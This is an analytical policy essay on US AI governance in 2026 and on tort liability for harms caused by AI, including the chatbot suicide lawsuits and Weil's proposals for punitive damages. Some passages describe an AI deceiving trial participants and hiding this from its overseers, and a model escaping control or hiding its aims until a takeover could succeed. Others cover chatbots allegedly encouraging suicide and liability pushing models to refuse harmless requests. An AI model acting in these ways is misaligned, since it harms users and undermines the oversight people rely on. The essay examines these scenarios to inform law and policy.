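Trump continued to prefer voluntary measures. On September 29, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

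The accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. But the signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law. California and New York both dropped outside audits, which were among the more contested parts of the state bills, so the companies' agreement to audits could help a later bill.

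On October 4, Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other leaders include the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Clayton said it would have 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. If that period began with the announcement, its recommendations are due around February 1, 2027, about a month after Democrats take control of Congress. Its charter directs it to strengthen responses to incidents under existing legal powers, which suggests Trump does not expect to ask for new ones.

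### Objections from both parties

Conservatives who oppose preemption mostly object to the federal government taking power from the states. DeSantis made that argument in December, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also criticized the order. Fortune (2026) reported in May that much of Trump's base favors regulating AI. Democrats tend to stress the protections people would lose.

Supporters of preemption warn against waiting. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. He is probably right politically, since each new law gains defenders. That also gives supporters a reason to offer more now. Carnegie found that federal regulation is most likely when industry fears a growing number of state requirements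 more than it fears any single federal rule. By that account, state laws help produce the national standard that the industry wants.

Critics also dispute the argument about China. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, wrote in August that Trump's ad hoc approach put American competitiveness at risk, and Senate Democrats said it was driving American companies toward cheaper Chinese AI. Price alone could explain much of that shift. A related point has better support. The Congressional Research Service notes that the sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its systems on an American model needs to know that the model will remain available. Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why a president worried about China would restrict Anthropic's models but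 not the chips China needs to build its own.

The events of June weaken the case for few rules more than the case for one national standard. An administration committed to light regulation still decided within weeks of Mythos that it needed to see dangerous models early, and then wanted to stop one. A later president facing a more capable model will probably want the same power.

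## What injured people can recover under existing law

Tort law applies to new technologies without new legislation, so people hurt by an AI model can already sue its developer. As Lawfare noted in 2024, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, which exposes frontier developers to considerable liability. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that a statute creating liability for software may be unnecessary, because no law shields software in general from lawsuits.

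RAND's 2024 study *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* covers four main grounds for suing over a disaster that an AI model causes or helps to cause: negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and public nuisance. Its lead author, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers so far, and that negligence law has serious gaps.

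### The chatbot cases

Most of the early suits concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia filed the first major one in October 2024 against Character.AI, its founders and Google, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all of the claims go forward, according to the Center for Humane Technology, a group that sided with Garcia. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several related suits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement sets no precedent, and Conway's ruling is a trial judge's decision that other courts need not follow.

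The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and missing warnings, each under strict product liability and negligence. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. More plaintiffs sued in October, three of them through Tech Justice Law (2026). None of these cases appears to have reached a jury verdict.

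| Case | Alleged harm | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court, Florida) | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026; the deal was still pending in late February |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (state court, California) | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide | The court coordinated it with other cases in February 2026 |
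| Suits by the estates of Suzanne Adams and her son (state and federal courts, California) | ChatGPT fed the delusions of the son, who killed Adams and himself | A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the son's case in April 2026 |
| Three suits over the Florida State University shooting (federal court, Florida) | A gunman used information from ChatGPT in a 2025 mass shooting | OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them in October 2026 |
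| Suit by Bowen Wan's parents (state court, California) | ChatGPT coached Wan off her epilepsy medication | The parents filed it in October 2026 |

### Duty

A negligence claim requires a duty of care. The Restatements, summaries of tort law that courts often follow, recognize a general duty to take reasonable care when one's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. This duty covers training, storing and releasing a dangerous model, and it protects strangers as well as customers.

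Two estates are suing OpenAI after a ChatGPT user killed his mother, Adams, and himself. The son's estate alleges in federal court that ChatGPT validated his belief that Adams was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate is suing in state court. The federal judge let the son's case proceed because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling does not settle whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty.

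Judges can also rule, for reasons of public policy, that a whole category of defendants owes no duty. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid licenses. A developer could argue that it likewise need not police every user of a general-purpose tool. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never answer for misuse, but accepts that judges may have to narrow the duty. Few people would want a developer to pay, for instance, because its model taught a beginner to code so well that the beginner could later rob a crypto wallet.

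### Breach

The injured person must next show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Judges sometimes explain this with a formula in which a defendant should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose another month of testing would cost $20 million and halve the chance of a $10 billion disaster. If that chance was 1% before the testing, the testing would prevent $50 million in losses on average and skipping it would be careless, but at 0.1% it would prevent only $5 million and skipping it would be reasonable. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so each side could find an expert to support its figure.

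Jurors in a negligence case will probably look for a concrete standard, such as what other developers do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry weight in these cases. They would help a plaintiff if the defendant skipped a test that its rivals run. If every developer tests poorly, the comparison helps the defendant. A court can still find the whole industry careless, but the plaintiff then has to show what developers should have done.

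The developer also holds most of the evidence. Once a case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can usually demand internal messages and test results through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for mental health risks to users, and that the model passed. Discovery should show which account is closer to the truth, but it can cost more than a plaintiff with a modest injury could recover.

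Ramakrishnan would reduce that cost by letting a plaintiff reach the jury with proof that a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide. Courts already let juries draw a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because that seldom happens unless somebody was careless. The proposal would help plaintiffs least when a model did what a criminal user asked.

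Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors stricter liability, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current law the plaintiff must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system doesn't count as one. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania case, *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which the state's supreme court said that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Saying so might only persuade the jury that the developer should never have released the model.

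Ramakrishnan's answer is convincing when a developer knew that a serious danger remained, but Weil's concern carries more weight when the developer ran every test then available and the failure was new. A jury could reasonably decide that such a developer had been careful, and the victims would then recover nothing in negligence.

### Causation

The plaintiff must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the model did. If the developer skipped a test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would probably have revealed the fault and led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil thinks this will be very difficult because AI models are opaque.

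Courts have relaxed the requirement to prove causation before. When a maker fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

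These doctrines are less useful if nobody knows which model was involved. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of its use, but a hacker who downloads an open-weight model may leave none. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem with the drug DES, and let victims who could not identify the manufacturer collect from several companies according to their market shares. A court might well refuse to extend that rule to AI, because makers of DES sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards.

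Suicide cases raise a different difficulty, because many things can contribute to a death. OpenAI has argued that Raine had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT. According to the family's lawyer, it also argues that Raine broke its terms of use. ThePrint quotes the lawyer as saying that Raine had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act."

When victims sue a developer over catastrophic harm, the greatest difficulty may be that a criminal used the model to cause it. A deliberate crime can relieve an earlier careless party of liability, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the party's conduct careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Victims of an attack with stolen model weights could draw a close analogy to that case.

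The analogy is weaker when a developer sells access to a model and a customer misuses it. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that a chatbot's maker isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Most people use the same facts innocently, whereas anthrax is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The plaintiffs will have a better case if they can point to warning signs in the gunman's conversations that OpenAI should have caught.

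A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a company's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, for example, the company can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. But the hospital must still prove its case, and the company can still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the break-in.

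### Losses that are only financial

Many of the losses from a cyberattack would be purely financial, and negligence law often does not compensate them. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps hackers shut down a port for a week. A grower whose fruit rots on the dock has lost property and has a reasonable claim. A trucking company that loses $2 million because no cargo arrives has lost only income, and in most states it would probably recover nothing.

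Courts adopted this limit partly because one accident can cost thousands of distant businesses money. Ramakrishnan points out that it may also bar negligence claims by direct victims, such as a customer defrauded by a developer's malfunctioning AI sales agent. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot sends sexual messages may also have no negligence claim, because the duty to avoid emotional harm is narrow too.

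Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty of care not to release an AI agent that does what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This would help the defrauded customer, but it would probably help the trucking company less because its loss is indirect.

### Product liability

Under product liability, a plaintiff might not have to prove carelessness, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. Conway ruled in Garcia that Character.AI's chatbot was a product, and a Missouri appeals court said the same of Lyft's ride-hailing app in 2025. In 2023, a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products, though it let negligence claims against them proceed. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a product. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began work in October 2024 on principles for AI liability that may help judges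 agree.

If ChatGPT is a product, California law offers two ways to prove that its design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the other test, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof matters because the company knows far more than the plaintiff about alternative designs. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a safer design was feasible.

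Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter, who had epilepsy, a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication, and that she died soon after taking her last dose. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less force. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit their daughter needed.

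The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule, but it does not show that the model would have followed the rule reliably or that the rule's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, and a ban on all guidance about medicines would deprive many of them of useful information. A narrower limit, such as refusing to help someone plan to stop seizure medication without a doctor, would be easier to defend as a safer design.

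Even a favorable ruling on chatbots would leave some of the worst cases uncovered, because product liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover harm from a model that was stolen from a developer's servers or that escaped while the developer was using it internally.

A recent California decision could narrow negligence claims too. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, patients sued a drug company for delaying a safer drug, without claiming that the one they had taken was defective. The state's supreme court assumed for the sake of argument that a company could owe a duty in such a case, but declined on policy grounds to recognize one. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* also quotes the court's "significant doubts" that California recognizes negligence claims over a nondefective product. The ChatGPT plaintiffs avoid this problem by alleging a defect. But a developer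 could cite the decision if its model worked as designed and a criminal used it to hurt people, though this would be awkward for a developer that denies its model is a product, as OpenAI does.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A court could avoid the questions of care and defect by treating frontier AI like blasting. The Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

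- how high the risk of harm is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how uncommon the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

The Third Restatement requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

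Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI should count as an abnormally dangerous activity, comparing it to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Only a few companies train frontier models, and however careful they are, they cannot yet guarantee that a model will behave safely. Weil's argument is respectable on two of the Second Restatement's factors, the size of the possible harm and the limits of what care can prevent.

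Ramakrishnan thinks courts are unlikely to agree. They have generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so a gun shop is not strictly liable for a murder committed by a customer. The rule also requires the activity to be uncommon, which will be harder to show as more companies build powerful models. The Third Restatement's commentary treats gas mains as common because they reach most buildings, even though a single company may run them. A judge could reason the same way about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

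Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would make developers pay for the harm useful abilities cause, even though developers collect only part of the value those abilities create. A developer liable for every misuse of computer code would have a reason to make its model refuse many harmless requests. A court would also struggle to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous, since attacking software and repairing it both start with finding a flaw.

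The doctrine fits loss of control better than misuse. A terrorist is not taking reasonable care, so a claim over a terrorist attack would have trouble meeting the Third Restatement's first requirement. If a model escapes while its developer is training it or using it internally, the developer is carrying on the dangerous activity itself, much like a blasting company. Relatively few companies run such experiments, so a plaintiff could also argue more plausibly that the activity is uncommon. Legislatures could impose strict liability more widely, as some of its advocates want, but a judge who followed either Restatement would probably limit it to cases like these.

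### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects online platforms from liability as publishers of their users' posts, but not from liability for content that a platform created or developed, even in part. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's answers count as content its developer helped create.

Developers can argue that a model resembles a search engine that displays extracts from websites, because it draws on text other people wrote and answers prompts its users supply. The argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a news article, but much less so when it composes something new, such as the 25-day plan that Wan's parents describe. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 might not protect content an AI generates, but that remark is not binding. The statute's wording favors the plaintiffs in most chatbot cases, though a developer might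 still win protection for passages its model copied.

The First Amendment may give developers a better defense. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that the amendment protects what chatbots produce, and that if courts agree, most negligence claims over that output will probably fail. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech, and the settlement leaves the question open. A ruling for developers would help them most where a model harms someone through words, and would do little for a company whose AI agent had hacked a power station.

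### Suits and investigations by officials

Officials can act under consumer protection law without waiting for an injured person to sue. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). An official who proves that a company misled the public usually need not prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest question in the private cases.

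The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could act if a company's public claims about safety did not match its conduct. The inquiry is unlikely to bring victims much money, because a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the FTC's ability to win refunds in court.

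### From individual deaths to large-scale harm

The chatbot cases show that families can get past a developer's motion to dismiss and into discovery, and that companies will sometimes settle. But judges ruling on such a motion assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the early rulings are weak evidence of how often plaintiffs will win.

These cases are also simpler to prove than cases arising from a catastrophe would be. The family usually knows which chatbot was involved and can read the conversations, and negligence law clearly covers deaths. After a large cyberattack, investigators might never identify the model, and many victims would have lost only money, which negligence law covers less clearly. Because tort law differs between states, one victim of the attack could have a product liability claim while another could sue only for negligence.

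Public nuisance, the fourth ground in RAND's study, might let officials sue over widespread harm as an interference with the public's rights. Some state and local governments used it to win large settlements from opioid makers, but Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment in 2021, ruling that the doctrine did not cover the sale of lawful products.

The Florida State University suits most closely resemble the misuse that worries legislators, because a criminal who had used the chatbot harmed several people. If the judge accepts OpenAI's argument about factual information, a developer could make the same argument after a biological attack in which its model had gathered and explained published research. If the judge rejects it, future victims will have a better chance of reaching discovery, but they will still have to prove that a careful developer would have stopped the attacker.

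## The case for liability, as the main instrument or a supplement

A victim who sued over an AI disaster today would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer might not have enough money to pay. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compares frontier AI to blasting, would change the law to address both problems. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability should be the main check on frontier developers and that regulation should cover what liability misses. He was answering *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which treats regulation as the main check and liability as a supplement.

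### Why developers should bear the risk

A company that releases a dangerous model collects the profit while strangers bear much of the risk. The people who might die in an attack planned with the model's help never agreed to that risk, and the model's price does not reflect it. Economists call this a negative externality, and they usually recommend making whoever creates the risk pay for it.

In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagined a company considering a release with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company expects to gain $50 billion. If each of the world's eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the risk costs $80 billion on average. The release is therefore worse for the world than no release unless customers gain at least $30 billion more than they pay, but a company that counted only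 its own money would go ahead.

A tax could also make developers pay for the risk they create. Taxing carbon dioxide works well because every ton does about the same damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. With AI, nobody can reliably measure how much risk a model adds before its release, but after an accident, investigators can often trace the harm to one model and its developer. Weil therefore concludes that the law should charge developers for AI risk through lawsuits.

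He also argues that officials need to know less to impose liability than to write safety rules. To write a safety rule, they must know which precaution works, and even the leading developers don't know how to make very capable models reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for new precautions, and to delay a release for six months if better tools for inspecting the model are on the way.

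Weil's plan combines strict liability, mandatory insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. He was still presenting it in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

### Strict liability and useful answers

Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide the hard question of what a careful developer would have done. But Ramakrishnan objects that developers would then pay for all of the harm their models cause while collecting only part of the benefit.

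Suppose people ask a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. In this invented example, the average user values the answer at $5, and one answer in ten million helps someone take a fatal overdose. If a life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 per answer, so society gains an average of $4 each time the chatbot answers. But if users pay a flat monthly fee, the developer earns almost nothing extra by answering and saves $1 in expected liability by refusing.

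Weil would reward useful work separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because even a heavily subsidized developer would still save money by refusing to answer. The government would have to subsidize particular kinds of answers, which would take great expertise to do well.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on everyday questions. His objection is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because the possible harm is much larger and the developer can reduce it without refusing to help ordinary users. Weil bases his case for strict liability on such dangers, and a legislature could limit strict liability to them.

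### The judgment-proof problem

Strict liability alone would not deal with the largest harms. Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible. A company that cannot pay for the worst harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.

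Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programs. A catastrophe would cause $200 billion in damage, but the developer can lose no more than it owns. The last two columns add each program's cost to the average loss that would remain.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the developer | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
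| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive program. Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic one.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because a company that takes enough care may owe no damages. That holds for the advanced program if a jury would accept it as reasonable, because the developer would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, compared with $60 million for the basic program. But the comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one, and avoiding liability saves the developer only $50 million on average. If juries insisted on the comprehensive program, a purely self-interested developer would still choose the basic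 one and risk bankruptcy.

A large judgment could even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer already facing bankruptcy might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it would be no worse off if the gamble failed.

He suggests, among other things, making officers and directors personally liable for some catastrophes, for instance when the company had not hired competent outsiders to look for the danger. They could not pay $200 billion either, but they might worry more about losing their own fortunes than about the company's bankruptcy.

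### Insurance that grows with capability

Weil would require a developer to show, before releasing a dangerous model, that it could pay for any harm the model caused. A regulator would set the required coverage based on its estimate of the worst harm the model could do. The developer could release the model only if it bought a policy for that amount or raised enough capital from investors to insure itself.

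Requiring insurance would help with developers who underestimate the danger. A chief executive who dismisses the risk of catastrophe won't fear a lawsuit over one, but an insurer has a reason to be cautious because it loses money if it misjudges the risk. Insurers could charge less for a well-tested model, which would reward safety as soon as the developer bought the policy. Weil prefers this to a license that officials grant or refuse, because the developer would go ahead only if the model was worth the premium.

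Weil told AXRP that the largest policies now cover about $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that would pay for 1,000 deaths, and a pandemic that killed a million people would cost a thousand times as much. No insurer would sell full coverage for such a risk, so requiring it would amount to a ban. If the regulator required only what insurers would sell, the judgment-proof problem would remain for larger harms. Weil acknowledges that requiring insurance is partly regulation, and the official who set the coverage would have much the same power as one who issued licenses.

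It is also unclear how well insurers would supervise developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap their payouts, that some experts think insurers' influence on customers' safety is overstated, and that insurers may refuse to cover unprecedented risks of unknown size.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would greatly increase duplicate coverage. For example, people who already have health insurance would also pay for a developer's liability insurance through higher prices. If the gain in safety is smaller than this extra cost, the rule leaves the people it is meant to protect worse off. This objection to strict liability is serious for ordinary injuries but matters less for catastrophes, which would overwhelm people's own policies too.

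### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's most original proposal addresses uninsurable catastrophes. Because a court could not collect damages after one, he would have courts charge developers for the risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a far greater one.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug that cannot find enough volunteers. The system deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

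Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own loss.
- C_T is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for.
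- E_P measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of that measure across all the smaller harms.

Here is an invented example. A deployment has a 1% chance of a $100 million harm and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion harm that nobody could pay for. N is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. C_T is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. Suppose the smaller harm happens, and treat its victims as one plaintiff with average elasticity, so that the last fraction equals 1. Then

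S = $1 billion × ($100 million ÷ $1 million) = $100 billion

The $100 billion award is a thousand times the victims' loss. It has to be that large because the developer pays it in only one deployment out of 100, and 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion, the expected cost of the risk.

The clinical trial figures don't include this last step. In them, the developer pays $2 billion once the smaller harm has happened, which covers the full risk only if that harm was certain. Weil also suggests at one point that C_T is the harm a system has done. On that reading, the award in the invented example would be $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million for a $1 billion risk. Weil's stated goal is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, which requires the larger award.

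Few developers could pay $100 billion, so the judgment-proof problem also arises in the smaller case. Weil recognizes this limit, and calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a court could collect if there are 1,000 warning cases for every catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. The invented example has ten warning cases, so if a court could collect at most $10 billion, the scheme would charge the developer for a catastrophe of at most $100 billion, a tenth of the harm it might cause.

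The method also needs an estimate of the chance of something that has never happened. Weil would have juries hear from experts who had tested the model for specific ways it could cause a disaster. If one expert put the chance at 0.01% and another at 1%, the award in the example would range from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

Weil answers that regulators must estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, and must do it earlier, before the model has failed in a way that reveals it. He also thinks that jurors' errors matter little if their awards are too high as often as too low, because developers respond to the average. The first answer is sound. The second holds only while developers can pay, since an award ten times too large costs a bankrupt company nothing extra, while one ten times too small saves it a great deal.

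The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that leaves juries less discretion, with damages that rise steeply with each danger sign on a fixed checklist. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and because many signs, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree.

### How large an award the Constitution allows

The awards Weil proposes would apply even to developers that were not malicious or reckless, and he thinks courts are unlikely to go that far on their own. A state legislature could change the rule, but it could not remove the limits the Supreme Court has derived from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

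In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. It said few punitive awards would satisfy due process if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits, and that one to one might be the limit when compensation is substantial. In the invented example, a nine-to-one award would be $900 million. For a risk worth $1 billion, the developer would then expect to pay $9 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of what Weil's method requires.

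A statute might persuade the Court to allow larger punitive awards. Weil points out that it would give developers clear notice of what they might owe, and lack of notice is one of the Court's main concerns. The Court also compares punitive awards with the civil penalties that legislators have set for similar conduct, so a statute with very large penalties would help justify very large awards. There is also precedent for counting potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, and several justices relied on the millions that the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim.

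But the plaintiff in that case was the potential victim. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Almost all the harm in Weil's calculation is harm that such people might have suffered, so a ratio of 1,000 would be hard to defend even if a statute authorized it. Legislators might have a better chance with a separate penalty paid to the government, which courts would review under the ban on excessive fines. But officials who fined companies for creating a risk would, in effect, be regulating them.

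### Preventing only the small cases

Developers who feared these awards might concentrate on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits. A company could stop the lawsuits by training its agent never to mislead a patient, for example, without reducing the catastrophic risk that the agent would seize control of computers if it ever had a good chance of succeeding.

Weil replies that his formula would not reward this. Suppose the developer in the invented example halves the chance of the smaller harm but does nothing about the catastrophe. C_T falls by half, so each award doubles to $200 billion. The developer still expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages and can reduce that amount only by lowering the catastrophic risk.

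Because of the elasticities, punitive damages would be larger when preventing the plaintiff's injury would also do more to reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. For the same loss, the first plaintiff would receive five times as much in punitive damages as the second, so developers would owe the most for accidents that share a cause with a possible catastrophe.

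This works in theory, but it depends on the developer being able to pay the doubled award. If a court could collect no more than $10 billion, halving the small cases would cut the developer's expected bill from about $100 million to about $50 million, so the developer would still have a financial reason to hide the symptoms. Weil also concedes that a developer able to prevent every small case would owe nothing.

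Some dangers might never cause a smaller harm first. For example, a model capable enough to plan a takeover might behave well until it was likely to succeed. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to come with a warning. He sees no strong reason to think such risks are typical, but if they turned out to be, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as with new drugs.

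### The effect on open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor how people use the copies or fix new faults in them, and users can remove the safeguards with a little extra training. If the developer were liable for everything people did with altered copies, it could limit its liability only by not publishing the weights. Open models also have large benefits that their developers don't capture. Outside researchers can examine how the models work, and smaller companies can build on them without depending on a few large companies.

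Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is a prominent skeptic of broad liability. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he expected it to deter developers from releasing open models. He has since proposed that government-supervised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that certification protect them from tort suits over customers' misuse. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball notes that since 1998 the Restatement's test for product designs has weighed their risks against their usefulness. Strict liability for releasing a model would be harsher than that test.

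Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, would go further and hold companies liable only for particular applications, not for the underlying model. Ramakrishnan rejects that view but agrees that strict liability can reach too far. Suppose a university obtains a model's weights, carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and harms a patient. Few people would want the original developer to pay if it had no reason to distrust the university.

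Strict liability could also have the opposite effect and encourage open release, because victims of a cyberattack have more trouble proving which model the attacker used if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law partly corrects this incentive, because a jury can treat a needlessly risky release as careless in itself. Under strict liability, a cynical developer would care only about whether victims could prove its model was involved.

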